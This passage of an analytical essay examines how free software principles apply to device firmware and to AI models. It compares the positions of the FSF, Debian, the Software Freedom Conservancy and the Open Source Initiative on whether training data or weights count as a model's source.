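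### Firmware that nobody is meant to change

The FSF is more tolerant of firmware that comes inside a device. Under its *Respects Your Freedom (RYF) certification requirements* for hardware, all of a product's software must be free. But there is an exemption for software inside secondary processors, such as the controller in a disk drive, if users are not meant to install software there after purchase. The exemption does not cover a PC's startup software, the BIOS, because it runs on the main processor.

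Stallman says in *Applying the Free Software Criteria* that the FSF doesn't count this firmware partly because no computer could comply if it did. He also argues from principle that a built-in program nobody can alter works the same way as a circuit nobody can alter, so people who accept the circuit have no reason to reject the program. The equivalence ends when a system has to load the firmware into the device, because then "some manufacturer can change it but you can't".

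Stallman's solution for firmware that a manufacturer could update is never to install an update, even one the user would like to have. Once the user installs updates, he reasons, the firmware is no longer like a circuit. He admits that this solution is "not entirely clean", but knows of no better way to reject nonfree software while using such devices.

Leah Rowe thinks the exemption is wrong. She founded Libreboot, a project that replaces the BIOS on some computers and had followed the FSF's rules. She told the mailing list libreplanet-discuss (2022) that the servers behind fsf.org and gnu.org ran Libreboot. *Binary Blob Reduction Policy* (Rowe, 2022) argues that software should be free whichever processor it runs on. One of its examples is the controller firmware in Libreboot-compatible ThinkPad laptops. The FSF exempted this firmware even though the manufacturer meant to update it and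 users can replace it.

Rowe objects mainly to the incentive for manufacturers. Users can see a blob that the operating system loads, and programmers can reverse-engineer it and substitute free code. Hiding the same blob in a chip on the device can make the product eligible for certification, even though replacing the blob may then require soldering. A Debian developer writing on grep.be (2026) joked that, by the FSF's logic, Windows would respect users' freedom if it came in read-only memory. *The FSF's relationship with firmware is harmful to free software users* (ariadne.space, 2022) describes how Purism, the maker of the Librem 5 phone, added a processor that loads the nonfree firmware, starts the main processor and then shuts itself off. This made the phone more complicated and the blobs harder to replace, and Purism still did not get the certification.

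The dispute also affects security. Processors contain microcode, low-level code that manufacturers update to fix faults, including serious security holes. Libreboot now includes these updates by default. Rowe argues that a processor already contains nonfree microcode, so refusing an update makes the machine buggier without making the user any freer. Stallman's position is consistent, but it harms the user rather than the manufacturer.

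The FSF does try to reduce hidden firmware. Its certification rules require manufacturers to adopt free software for secondary processors within a reasonable time after it becomes available. In late 2025, the FSF launched LibrePhone, a project to reverse-engineer the blobs in phones. In *Perfection is the enemy of good*, pabs (2025) reports proposing a rule closer to Rowe's view, under which the FSF would certify nonfree firmware on secondary processors only if users can replace or modify it. The FSF had not accepted the proposal by October 2025.

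### Debian's vote on firmware

In 2022, Debian's developers voted on whether their official installer should include nonfree firmware. In its Social Contract, a statement of principles, the project had promised that Debian would remain entirely free. But many computers could not use their Wi-Fi, or sometimes their graphics, without firmware that the official installer left out.

According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2022), the winning option added a sentence to the Social Contract that allows nonfree firmware on official installation media. The installer would enable firmware where the hardware needs it, tell users what it had loaded, and let them switch it off where possible. The developers split almost evenly on whether to keep a fully free installer alongside the new one, and the version that would have done so lost to the winning option by 169 votes to 163. Support for shipping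 the firmware was broad, as a proposal to keep nonfree software out of all official installers lost to "none of the above" by 197 to 135.

Josefsson, who had proposed keeping the firmware out, wrote in *Coping with non-free Debian* (2023) that Debian could no longer claim to be 100% free. The FSF had never endorsed Debian, because Debian also hosts a repository of nonfree software. But it says that until 2022 Debian came fairly close, as users could easily install only the free parts. It now complains that the installer Debian recommends puts all the nonfree firmware on most computers without asking. The FSF objects because most people take what an installer gives them, so an option to refuse does little to protect their freedom.

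A distro that offered weights without training data could expect the same objection if the FSF decided that weights are not source. Moving the weights to an optional repository would not avoid the objection. Debian's developers discussed a rule against models without training data in 2025, but the proposer withdrew it.

### Readability or equal power

Stallman accepts built-in firmware that nobody can change, but he objects when the manufacturer has a power over the device that its owner lacks. Exempting built-in firmware makes little sense if the source rule is meant to let people read the software they run, because firmware in a sealed chip is at least as unreadable as firmware on a disk.

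By this standard, open weights are better than a binary blob but still fall short. OpenAI and its users can both fine-tune gpt-oss, whereas the owner of a Wi-Fi chip usually has no practical way to adjust its firmware. But only OpenAI can remove a set of documents from the training data and train the model again. Stallman objects even to firmware that changes only when someone installs a new version, so OpenAI's inability to change copies that people have already downloaded does not by itself answer his objection. His exemption for circuits does not cover weights either, because he treats anything that people install with a distro as ordinary software.

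Another of Stallman's arguments is more favorable to open weights. He does not ask people to reject chips with nonfree designs, because individuals cannot make chips at home and would gain little control from a free design. Software is different, he says, because a computer that can run a program is also powerful enough to change it. A computer that can run gpt-oss is nowhere near powerful enough to retrain it, so an individual user loses less from missing training data than from missing source code. But people can pool their resources. Leela Zero's developers asked volunteers to share training that Debian estimated would take one ordinary computer about 1,700 years. Stallman also expects his argument about chips to stop applying once people can make them at home, and it would likewise stop applying to models if individuals could afford to retrain them.

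Others want source to be readable for its own sake. A contributor to the Debian mailing list (2025) accepted that weights are enough for some changes, but objected that they do not show how developers built a model or what choices they made in labeling the data. If OpenAI deleted the training data for gpt-oss, the model would become more acceptable under a rule about equal power, because not even OpenAI could then retrain it from the original data. It would become less acceptable under a rule about readability, because nobody could ever check what the model had learned from.

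## The FSF's argument for releasing training data

The FSF's case for releasing training data is mostly about users' control. Its staff argue that people who have a model's weights but not its data cannot make the model do their computing as they wish. The FSF came to this view over several years, and it asked less of developers in its earlier statements than in its later ones.

### How the FSF reached its position

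The most direct way to apply the free software definition to a model is to compare training with compilation. The training program corresponds to the compiler, the training data to the source code, and the weights to the object code. By this analogy, a company that publishes only weights is releasing a program without its source code, as Xerox did with its printer software.

In August 2023, the developers of the text editor GNU Emacs were discussing features that would connect it to language models. One of them asked whether the models were "just data" or more like object code. Stallman tentatively concluded that the "precise question is not crucial". He was certain that models are part of what controls a system's behavior, so he thought developers should release them under a free license. In the examples he had heard of, companies instead either kept the model on a server or released it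 under a license that restricted freedom 0.

This answer supports a weaker demand than the comparison with compilation, which treats weights as object code and so implies that users need the training data as well as a license. If weights matter because they control behavior, a free license for the weights already gives users a lot. gpt-oss came with such a license two years later.

By October 2024 the FSF had set up a working group to decide when a machine learning application, including its software, model and data, is free. The Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024), a monthly newsletter, summarized the group's preliminary view that the software should be free, and that the training data and related scripts should respect all users, following the four freedoms. The news site FOSS Force quotes the group's statement, which extends the condition to "all its training data".

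Zoë Kooyman, the FSF's executive director, and Krzysztof Siewicz, its licensing and compliance manager, explained the position in February 2025 at FOSDEM, a large free software conference in Brussels. They called the work unfinished and said they were not experts in machine learning. *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications* nevertheless lists three points under the heading "What we know": users should get everything they need to control the computing they do with machine learning, training data should be free, and users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as fine-tune it.

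The same slides state that the parts of an application that are not software have no equivalent of source code. The FSF's present case therefore does not depend on the comparison with compilation. Kooyman and Siewicz instead named the parts that matter for studying or modifying a model, including its training data, test data, structure and training settings.

The FSF speakers also refused to design the standard around large language models, whose training data is the hardest to release. They pointed out that many machine learning systems are smaller and use manageable amounts of data, and they thought such systems might become more common. They argued that if the FSF lowered its standard to suit how companies build language models today, users would trade freedom for convenience. They wanted a standard for the next 40 years and did not mind if some current models failed it.

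In March 2026 the FSF urged Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and similar companies to release their models to users in full, including the complete training inputs, according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*. The FSF had received a settlement notice in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate archives to train its models. One of the books was *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Stallman to which the FSF holds the copyright. The FSF said that if it ever joined such a lawsuit and found its license violated, it would ask for "user freedom as compensation".

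The legal threat was weak. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* explains that the court had ruled that training on the books was fair use, and had left open only whether downloading them was legal. Fair use does not require the copyright holder's permission, so a company whose use is fair can ignore any conditions attached to it. The FSF's book also came under a license that lets anyone use it for any purpose without payment. But the appeal clarified the FSF's position. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so the FSF was asking on behalf of people who use a model only through a company's servers.

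In August 2026, Stallman told Hall that since January he had heard of a language model that "seems to be released with freedom, including the training inputs". He said the FSF would describe the model as free if this proved true, but he did not name it.

The FSF does not appear to have published final criteria. FOSDEM's announcement of the 2025 talk, *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications*, described a statement of criteria as in preparation, and the speakers predicted that it would not take years. Twenty-two months later, the December issue of the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) lists no such statement in its contents. In a November post on the FSF's site, *Aaron Swartz's legacy lives on, but who profits from it?*, O'Brien (2026) urges the makers of language models to give users "true freedom and control" but mentions no criteria.

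The FSF's catalog of free programs, the Free Software Directory, does not apply the preliminary view either. *Machine Learning Team* explains that the directory's editors evaluate only the software in a machine learning application, though they warn that the application's data and models may also affect users' freedom. A free program can therefore qualify for the catalog even if its developer has not released the model's training data.

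### The argument in four steps

The FSF has made its case in talks, posts and interviews. Put together, they amount to this argument:

1. People should control their own computing.
2. To control it, they must be able to study and change the programs that do it.
3. For a model, this requires all the training inputs, and the weights alone are not enough.
4. A model released without its training inputs is therefore nonfree.

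The first two steps come from the general case for free software. The GNU Project argues that a nonfree program controls its users and the developer controls the program, which makes the program "an instrument of unjust power". Step 3 is specific to machine learning.

A model with a single weight makes step 3 easier to see. Suppose a developer wants to predict y from x with the formula y = wx, and has three examples: (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 9). A standard method, least squares, picks the w that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For this formula, the answer is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

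w = (1·2 + 2·4 + 3·9) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 37/14 ≈ 2.64

Now suppose that the third example was a recording error. The developer deletes it and fits the model again:

w = (1·2 + 2·4) / (1² + 2²) = 10/5 = 2

Someone who received only the number 2.64 can change it to anything, including 2. But they cannot work out that training without the third example gives 2, because many different data sets produce 37/14, such as the single example (14, 37). They also cannot discover that the data contained an error.

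They could still reach 2 by fine-tuning if they had a good example of their own. Suppose they train the weight on (1, 2), using the update rule from ordinary training with a learning rate of 0.25. Each step halves the distance between w and 2, so the weight moves from 2.64 to 2.32, then to 2.16 and 2.08. This works because they already know what a correct example looks like, and because a model with one weight has no other abilities to damage. In a language model, the same weights contribute to many abilities, so correcting one behavior can disturb others.

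The word "all" in step 3 is harder to justify, even in this small case. Someone who knew the faulty example and the sum of the squares, 14, could remove the example's effect without seeing the other two. Multiplying w by 14 gives the sum of the products, 37. Subtracting the faulty example's share from both sums leaves (37 − 27) / (14 − 9) = 2. Nobody has an equally short set of totals for a large neural network, where each training step depends on the ones before it. But the calculation shows that a developer could sometimes let users make a particular change without giving them the complete data.

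### Whose computing and whose control

Step 1 is easiest to accept for someone who runs a model on their own computer to draft letters or sort photographs. The computing is theirs, and only the developer also has power over it. Many people instead use models that run on a company's servers, where, Stallman told Hall, even a free program gives its users no control. By his reasoning, publishing the training data would make such a model free, but its users would gain control only by running their own copy or finding someone they trust to run it.

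The argument helps even less when a model makes decisions about people who never use it. If a bank runs a free model to score loan applications, the bank has all four freedoms, but its use of the model gives the applicants none of them. The bank may remove a bias from the model or add one, and the free software definition lets it keep its changed version private. If the original developer published the training data, a refused applicant's lawyer could examine it, but would not see the bank's own fine-tuning examples and could not find out why the applicant was refused.

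An audience member at FOSDEM raised a version of this problem when he asked whether the FSF could use Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, which he described as forbidding automated decisions about people that nobody can explain. The article is narrower and mainly limits fully automated decisions. The FSF speakers replied that the issue affected their work at least indirectly, because they want people to be free to understand what is inside a machine learning application. That freedom would help an applicant only if the bank disclosed which model it used and what it had changed. The four freedoms do not require the bank to disclose either.

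A dispute over emergency shutoffs in September 2026 exposed the same gap. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had ordered a study of whether the state should require a "kill switch" in the most capable models. Hall (2026), in *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches*, reports that Greg Farough, the FSF's campaigns manager, accepted the idea of a switch but objected to giving model providers such centralized power over people's computing. He also didn't trust an independent organization to verify the switches. Hall took him to be implying that only the person using the software should be able to activate the switch, a view Hall shares.

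A switch that only the user can press would protect the user from a malfunctioning model or a meddling developer, but it would not protect the victims of a user who directs a model to attack a hospital's computers. Stallman says criminal law should deal with people who misuse ordinary software in this way, and the FSF could say the same about models. But then step 1 would settle only how users and developers should share power, not what either of them owes to everyone else.

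Step 2 was nearly self-evident for the Xerox printer, since the lab's programmers could not add an alert without changing the code. It is less obvious for language models, because a user who cannot program can still change much of what a model does by giving it instructions in ordinary language. However, the developer decides in training which instructions the model will refuse, and a company that hosts the model can replace it overnight. A user who has the weights can keep the old version and can try to train the refusals away, so the ability to change a model gives users control that instructions cannot. It remains to be shown how much more the training data adds.

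### Why weights might not be enough

The FSF's main practical reason for step 3 is bias. At FOSDEM, its speakers argued that fine-tuning does not give users enough freedom because, as far as they knew, it cannot remove a bias that a model has already learned, and only retraining from scratch can. A few minutes later, they listed as an open question whether bias can be removed by working on the finished model or always requires retraining.

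So the speakers were less sure of their reason than of their conclusion, since their slides listed retraining among the things they knew. The question needs experiments, and a talk by two people who disclaimed expertise does not settle it. One experimental result would not settle it either, because some biases may be much easier to train away than others.

The FSF could defend step 3 without any claim about bias by relying on the principle behind Stallman's objection to updatable firmware, that a developer should not keep a power that users lack. On this principle, anyone without the training data would lack control, however well fine-tuning worked. This defense is safer, but it requires readers to accept a stronger claim, and a user who can already get the model to behave as they wish might reasonably wonder what injustice remains.

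Others have offered reasons that do not depend on individual control. The opening post of *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argues that most of the work on many models goes into collecting and curating the data, and that outsiders cannot contribute to that work if they cannot see the data. The poster found it ironic that the FSF, rather than the Open Source Initiative, was insisting on something so important for collaboration, which open source supporters used to present as their main concern. This is a good argument for anyone who wants to improve a model with other people, even if fine-tuning can fix every fault that a single user cares about.

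FOSS Force adds that users cannot know whether the training data is free without access to it. This is true, but it will persuade only people who already think the data should be free.

Step 4 follows from the other three only if partial control has no value. The FSF accepts this premise. Its speakers told the FOSDEM audience that something "almost free" is not free, and that accepting such compromises would erode the possibility of full freedom. The rule puts gpt-oss, which anyone can download and fine-tune, in the same category as Claude, which nobody outside Anthropic can copy. A free-or-nonfree label suits the maintainers of a free software distribution, who must either include a model or leave it out, but it doesn't help someone choose between two models that both fail.

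### Data that developers should not publish

The FSF's demand for training data is hardest to defend when publishing the data would hurt someone. In its October 2024 statement, quoted in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, the FSF considered personal medical data and accepted that a developer may have "valid moral reasons" for withholding it. The FSF would still call the whole application nonfree, but said that using it "could be ethically excusable".

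A hospital might train a model to find tumors in its patients' scans and give the weights to a second hospital, which uses a different scanner and gets worse results. The second hospital can fine-tune the model on its own patients' scans, and this may well fix the problem. But if the first hospital labeled some scans wrongly, the second cannot find and remove them without the training data. On the FSF's view, the second hospital lacks full control over its computing, the first was right to protect its patients, and the doctors may be justified in using the model anyway.

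These judgments are consistent with each other but hard to reconcile with the GNU Project's claim that a nonfree program is an instrument of unjust power. The first hospital has more power over the model than the second, yet it does not seem to have done anything unjust. If the FSF keeps the exception, "nonfree" can no longer mean that a developer has wronged the users, only that they lack something, perhaps for a good reason.

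By February 2025, the FSF's staff seemed less certain of the exception. In their slides, they asked whether it is morally justifiable to use an application whose training data is unavailable. They described a socially useful system that needs other people's private information because a user's own data would not be enough to train it. They did not say whether people should use it.

A reply in the forum discussion, which defends the Open Source Initiative's position, gives more weight to the medical exception. It argues that the FSF agrees with the Open Source Initiative that training data is not source code in the usual sense, and that the FSF has not unequivocally said that developers must share the data. The slides from FOSDEM confirmed the first point a few months later. The second point confuses whether people may use a model without its data with whether they may call that model free.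 The FSF left room only for using it.

Another audience member at FOSDEM raised a harder example, a system that detects images of child sexual abuse. Its developers need such images to train it, and publishing them would harm the victims again. Patients might agree to share their scans, but no consent could make these images acceptable to distribute. A detector trained on them could therefore never be free under the FSF's standard.

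The speakers acknowledged the dilemma and said that people may have to consider whether a nonfree system is sometimes morally justifiable, but stressed that this was a question they were asking themselves, not their answer. They also argued that if the FSF offered an easy exception to its strict rule, fewer developers would look for methods that avoid private or harmful data. This is plausible for medical models, where a developer might find patients who agree to publication. The argument is weaker for the detector, unless someone can build one that works without the images.

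Abuse-image detectors also show that giving users control over their computing can do little for the people a system affects. The users are companies and police forces that scan other people's pictures. If a detector wrongly flags someone's holiday photographs, that person has good reason to want it inspected, but does not want the training images published and would gain little from a license to modify the software.

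The speakers suggested a third description, "free but trapped", for models whose data cannot be released for legal reasons. The phrase comes from an older problem with the programming language Java. Developers could release a Java program under a free license, but people needed nonfree software to run the program until programmers wrote a free implementation of Java. The FSF called such programs trapped.

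The comparison helps separate what a developer has chosen to withhold from what the developer cannot release, but it has two weaknesses. First, a trapped Java program could run unchanged once a free implementation existed, whereas a model retrained on free data would have different weights and might behave differently. Second, a trapped program is itself free, while the October 2024 statement calls a model with private medical data nonfree, so the FSF would have to decide which label applies. The speakers presented the idea only as a question.

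### The Software Freedom Conservancy's ideal

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, published its own view three days after the FSF's statement of October 2024. It had convened a committee in 2022, after Microsoft announced GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. The committee's statement, presented in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), describes an ideal programming assistant and sets no minimum standard, because the committee feared that a minimum would lead to a race to the bottom in which companies would claim to be free enough.

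| | FSF's position so far | Software Freedom Conservancy's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | All machine learning applications | Language models that assist programmers |
| Training data | Free, for all users | Fully identified, and public on the internet under a free or open source license |
| Permitted uses | Any | Writing free and open source software only |
| Licensing of outputs | No position given at FOSDEM | The system helps users find and add the required notices |
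| Status | Preliminary, with formal criteria planned | An aspiration, expressly not a definition |

The FSF and the Conservancy want much the same from developers, but the Conservancy chose an easier case, programming assistants. These can be trained without medical records or abuse images, and programmers have already published large amounts of code under free licenses. Its committee could therefore ask for all training data to be public without deciding what to do when publication would hurt someone.

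The Conservancy also paid more attention to what a model produces. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, and the original license may require credit or impose copyleft. The Conservancy's ideal assistant would notify the programmer when this happens and mark the passage correctly. When an audience member at FOSDEM asked how the FSF would handle data whose license requires attribution, the speakers called it a challenge but gave no answer.

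The FSF and the Conservancy disagree most sharply over use. The Conservancy's ideal assistant would never help to write proprietary software. A license with that condition would violate freedom 0 in the same way as Meta's ban on military uses. The FSF's speakers, Kooyman and Siewicz, faced a similar question when someone asked whether their criteria would consider environmental damage. One of them replied that the FSF could almost guarantee they would not, because a limit on use would make the system nonfree even if the staff personally thought the limit would benefit the world. The Conservancy avoids an outright contradiction by describing a system it would like to see, without proposing a license.

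Both organizations rejected the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, which was released at the end of that month. In a summary that the Free Software Foundation included in its newsletter, Bradley Kuhn of the Conservancy objected that the definition does not require language models to be reproducible. He quoted the Initiative's reason, that it saw no point in a definition that "no existing AI system could currently meet".

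## Other answers to what counts as a model's source

The phrase "preferred form for making changes" comes from the GNU General Public License, the FSF's main copyleft license. It works well for ordinary programs because the form that is easiest to edit also allows every change. Debian, for example, insists on the original versions of JavaScript files that have been "minified", or shrunk by deleting spaces and shortening names, and the originals are easier to read and edit. But a model may have more than one source, as a participant in a debate among Debian's developers pointed out in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). People who fine-tune a model start from its weights, while people who retrain it start from the data.

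The FSF wants users to have all the training inputs, whatever it calls the data. If a developer cannot share some of the data, the Open Source Initiative accepts a description of it instead. Some developers consider the weights alone to be source.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source software already required source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. When the Initiative set out to define open source AI, nobody had a clear answer to what that form was for AI, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. The Initiative consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Its board approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

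The definition takes its four freedoms from the FSF's. To exercise them, users need the preferred form for making modifications, which for the Open Source Initiative has three parts:

- Data information: a description of the training data that is detailed enough for someone with the right skills to build "a substantially equivalent system".
- Code: the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under a license that the Initiative has approved.
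- Parameters: the weights, under terms that the Initiative has approved.

The definition sets the same requirements for weights as for a whole system, so a developer cannot avoid the first two parts by claiming to offer only "open source weights".

What counts as adequate data information depends on the kind of data. The Open Source Initiative recognizes four classes, and developers may use all of them to train an open source model:

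| Class of data | Who can get it | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone, with permission to copy, change and reshare it | The data |
| Public | Anyone, for as long as it stays online | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Anyone who meets the supplier's terms, which may include a fee | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Nobody else, for a reason such as privacy | A detailed description of what it is and how the developer collected, selected and labeled it |

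The first row is stricter than the definition itself, which requires a list of publicly available data and where to obtain it but does not explicitly require developers to provide any data. A developer could therefore satisfy the definition's wording with a good list and still fall short of the Initiative's own explanation.

### Why the Initiative accepts a description

Developers are often allowed to train on data that they are not allowed to share. EU copyright law permits some training on copyrighted text, but the permission does not cover redistributing it. Patients may let researchers train a medical model on their scans without agreeing to have the scans published. Copyright also varies between countries, and the Initiative gives the example of Italy's state copyright on the statue of David. Any very large collection will contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the Initiative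 does not want a model to lose its open source status whenever someone finds such material.

The Initiative also denies that training data is source code. People write the Linux kernel line by line, whereas a language model acquires its abilities in training, often in ways its makers cannot predict or explain. Volunteers who examined existing systems for the Initiative concluded that the code for training and data processing matters more than the data for modifying a model.

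Aigars Mahinovs, a Debian developer, gave a sharper version of this argument. He argued that the source is the pipeline, the code that gathers and filters the data, and that the data is only an intermediate product (Mahinovs 2025). Someone who wants to drop a website from the training data would change a line in the pipeline and run it again, not delete pages by hand from a vast text file. He thought Debian should accept a pipeline that downloads a public collection too large for Debian to host. His example was a set of web pages from the Common Crawl archive that takes up 468 tebibytes (about 515 trillion bytes) uncompressed.

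The argument assumes, as Mahinovs acknowledged, that other people can rerun the pipeline. They can if it draws on a fixed public archive, but not if it draws on a hospital's private scans. A pipeline that collects live web pages will return different text each year.

The Initiative's remaining reason is practical, as it expects a rule requiring open data to confine open source AI to a tiny niche. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on the Initiative's forum, calls this a straw man, since critics are asking only for the licensing that the software definition has required for decades. The size of the niche is also a weak reason for choosing a definition. When the GNU Project began, its founder had no free operating system to use, and he set out to write one instead of relaxing his standard to fit existing software.

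### Objections to data information

Users cannot do everything with a description that they could do with the data. In the earlier example of the tumor model, the second hospital could follow the first hospital's description to build a data set with the same structure from its own patients, which is how the Initiative expects hospitals to use data information. But it could not find the first hospital's labeling errors. In 2025, Debian published a proposal on AI models that included a similar objection. The objection was that someone who collects other data and writes new training software from a developer's description has made a "mimic" of the original work, not a reproduction.

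The Initiative replies that users can still add their own private data to what the developer released, or leave out the unshareable part and retrain on the rest. This works when the unshareable part is small or the user has similar data. A hospital has such data, but a patients' group that suspects the model misses tumors in women probably does not.

The standard is also vague. Without paying to build a system, nobody can be sure that a description would let a skilled person build a "substantially equivalent" one. In *The Open Source(ish) AI Definition (OSAID)*, another discussion on the forum, one participant agreed that developers could exploit the ambiguity to claim compliance falsely, but wanted to keep some of it. The participant argued that the software definition is ambiguous too, and that the community settles doubtful cases when it reviews licenses. The comparison does not help much,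 because the Initiative reviews only legal documents and has said it will not review individual AI systems.

It did let volunteers test the definition on some models before releasing it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licenses. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had unsuitable terms, or both. The definition is therefore strict enough to exclude the best-known open-weight models of its time, though it is imprecise about borderline cases.

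Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, said a year later that most AI vendors had not accepted the Open Source Initiative as an authority, according to FOSS Force (2025). He added that the Initiative had hoped to reduce "openwashing", or falsely calling something open source, but still named it as the problem in its own anniversary report. The Initiative agrees that many people still use "open source AI" to mean open weights only. This is evidence about the definition's influence, but a company's refusal to follow a standard does not make the standard wrong.

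The Initiative has promised to develop the definition as the technology changes, and has asked people who work on medical and other non-generative systems for advice. In November 2026 it reported on the first of its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of meetings about the definition's future. Its website still listed version 1.0 of the definition on December 1, when it published *ATO 2026* (2026), a post about the state of open source AI.

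### The case for weights as source

In *Proposal Alternative* (2025), Sam Hartman, another Debian developer, argued that training costs so much that the model itself is often the preferred form for modification, especially for large language models. He did not believe that people who wanted to change a model's behavior would start from the original data, even if they had it.

Hartman compared fine-tuning all of a model's weights to working in Smalltalk, a programming system in which people change a running program and save its whole state to a file for the next programmer to load and continue from. LoRA, a method that takes less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of numbers to add to them. He compared it to distributing a patch with a program.

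Russ Allbery, the former maintainer of Debian's Backgammon package, thought that adapting a model was more like using someone else's code as a library without modifying it. This comparison fits LoRA fairly well, since LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but not full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Model makers also fine-tune their own base models, so users who fine-tune a model are doing what its makers do.

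A post in *Training data access*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, makes a second argument, that a model's mathematical operations are exactly the same whether or not anyone knows the training data. In the earlier one-weight example, y = 2.64x fully specifies how the model computes y. The three training examples explain where 2.64 came from but add nothing to the calculation. The post concludes that training data is a separate asset, "somewhat useful" for understanding a model but much less so than source code is for understanding a program.

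Mahinovs compared a model to a map. A developer on an island with an offline copy of OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, can add the island's roads without having the government records and thousands of small corrections used to build the rest of the map. In the same way, the developer can teach a language model about the island without retraining it. The comparison is less helpful for removing things, because a country can be found and deleted in a map file, but a language model's knowledge of a country has no specific location in the model.

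People who run the weights on their own computers also don't depend on the provider, which cannot withdraw the model, raise its price or read their documents. For a law firm with confidential files, this may matter more than any change it could make with the training data. But any nonfree program that runs offline, including Xerox's printer software, gives its users the same independence. This is a good reason to prefer open weights to a closed service, but weights count as source only if people can also make the changes they want.

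### Objections to weights as source

People who have only a model's weights cannot make some changes to it. One example from Debian's 2025 proposal is improving the architecture, since weights trained for one arrangement of layers generally do not fit a very different one. The proposal also mentions changing the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model processes, or the context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. However, developers have extended both by training existing weights further on their own data.

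Stefano Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist at Télécom Paris and a Debian developer, took a position between the two sides. He accepted that most changes to big models will start from the weights, but insisted that the most general way of modifying a model requires the full data and pipeline. He thought Debian could debate how much to require without denying that having the data is better.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "preferred". A large language model's source is its weights if the word refers to the form that most people choose for most changes, but its training inputs if the word refers to the form that permits the widest range of changes. Ordinary programs never required this distinction because their source code is both. Defenders of weights can reply that someone who retrains from scratch has made a new model instead of modifying the old one. But programmers also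 compile a program from scratch after each edit, and nobody calls the result a different program for that reason.

Allbery (2025) objected mainly that source should let people audit a program as well as change it, so that they can see how it works and who has tampered with it. For example, a company might train an open-weight model to praise its own products. If others had the training data, they could look for the examples responsible, remove them and, at least for a small model, train it again. Otherwise they would have to reverse-engineer the model from its weights.

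*Training data access* replies that even people with the data usually cannot explain a complex model's decisions. This is fair, but Allbery's auditor has a more modest task, because planted advertisements can be visible in a data set even if nobody understands how they affect the weights. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025), an exchange between readers of the news site LWN, a commenter called taladar argued more generally that free software concepts will be hard to apply to models as long as even experts struggle to correct individual faults deliberately.

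Under Hartman's proposal, weights would not count as source if the original developer had a better form for making changes and kept it private. Allbery's standard is stricter, since he would require the data even if the developer had deleted it. Hartman's condition is closer to the idea of equal power, but it makes the answer depend on what developers do in private. Sam Johnston, who also took part in the Debian debate, accepted in *A Different Take on AI* (2025) that people should look at what authors actually do, but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that users need the data too because some authors will certainly use it.

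### Three models under each answer

The answers give different results for the same releases. OpenAI released gpt-oss under an Apache license but keeps its training data secret. The hospital could release its tumor model's weights and code under free terms and describe its scans in detail, but it cannot share the scans. OLMo comes with its training inputs.

| What counts as enough | gpt-oss: secret data | Tumor model: described data | OLMo: published data |
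|---|---|---|---|
| All training inputs (FSF) | Nonfree | Nonfree, though people may be justified in using it | Free if all the data is free |
| Weights, code and data information (Open Source Initiative) | Not open source | Open source if the description is good enough | Open source |
| Weights alone | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Weights, unless the maker keeps a better form private (Hartman) | Depends on how OpenAI changes it | Depends on how the hospital changes it | Passes |

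The FSF and the Open Source Initiative agree about gpt-oss, the most common kind of release of the three. Despite their public disagreement, they reach different results only for the tumor model. The FSF's result for OLMo is conditional because its preliminary criteria require free data, and public data is not always free.

Hartman's condition could accept a giant company's language model and reject a hospital's tumor detector, even though the hospital disclosed far more. Retraining a large language model costs so much that its maker has a strong reason to adjust the existing weights instead. A tumor detector may be cheap to retrain, so the hospital would probably correct its labels and start again from the scans. The detector would then fail the condition because the hospital really uses the power that its private data gives it.

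### Debian's attempt to decide

Debian had a practical reason to choose between these answers. Only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG) may enter "main", the package section that makes up its official distribution, and the DFSG require source code without defining it.

In May 2019, the Debian developer Mo Zhou circulated a draft policy on machine learning that introduced the term "ToxicCandy" for a model with a free license whose training data is unknown or nonfree. Hutchings (2019), in *Bits from /me*, noticed that the draft also classed any model with unknown or nonfree data as nonfree, and asked whether ToxicCandy models were included. Another developer worried that the name would prejudice people. Zhou answered in *Concern for* (2019) that he had meant to warn developers about difficult questions of copyright and freedom, and offered "SemiFree" as an alternative.

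The policy remained unofficial. In October 2024, Zhou wrote in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024) that he still considered ToxicCandy the policy's most important concept. In April 2025 he asked Debian's developers to vote on a general resolution, the project's formal process for collective decisions. Debian lists eight developers who seconded his Proposal A. A model with a free license but without its original training data or training program would not comply with the DFSG under this proposal and could not enter main. The proposal did not settle whether such models could go into the section for nonfree software.

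Besides comparing training with compilation, Zhou made an argument about security. If a developer fixed a dangerous fault by publishing new weights, others would see only that many numbers had changed and couldn't understand the fix. Without the training data, nobody could check whether a model had learned from code under the GPL, or remove that code and retrain the model.

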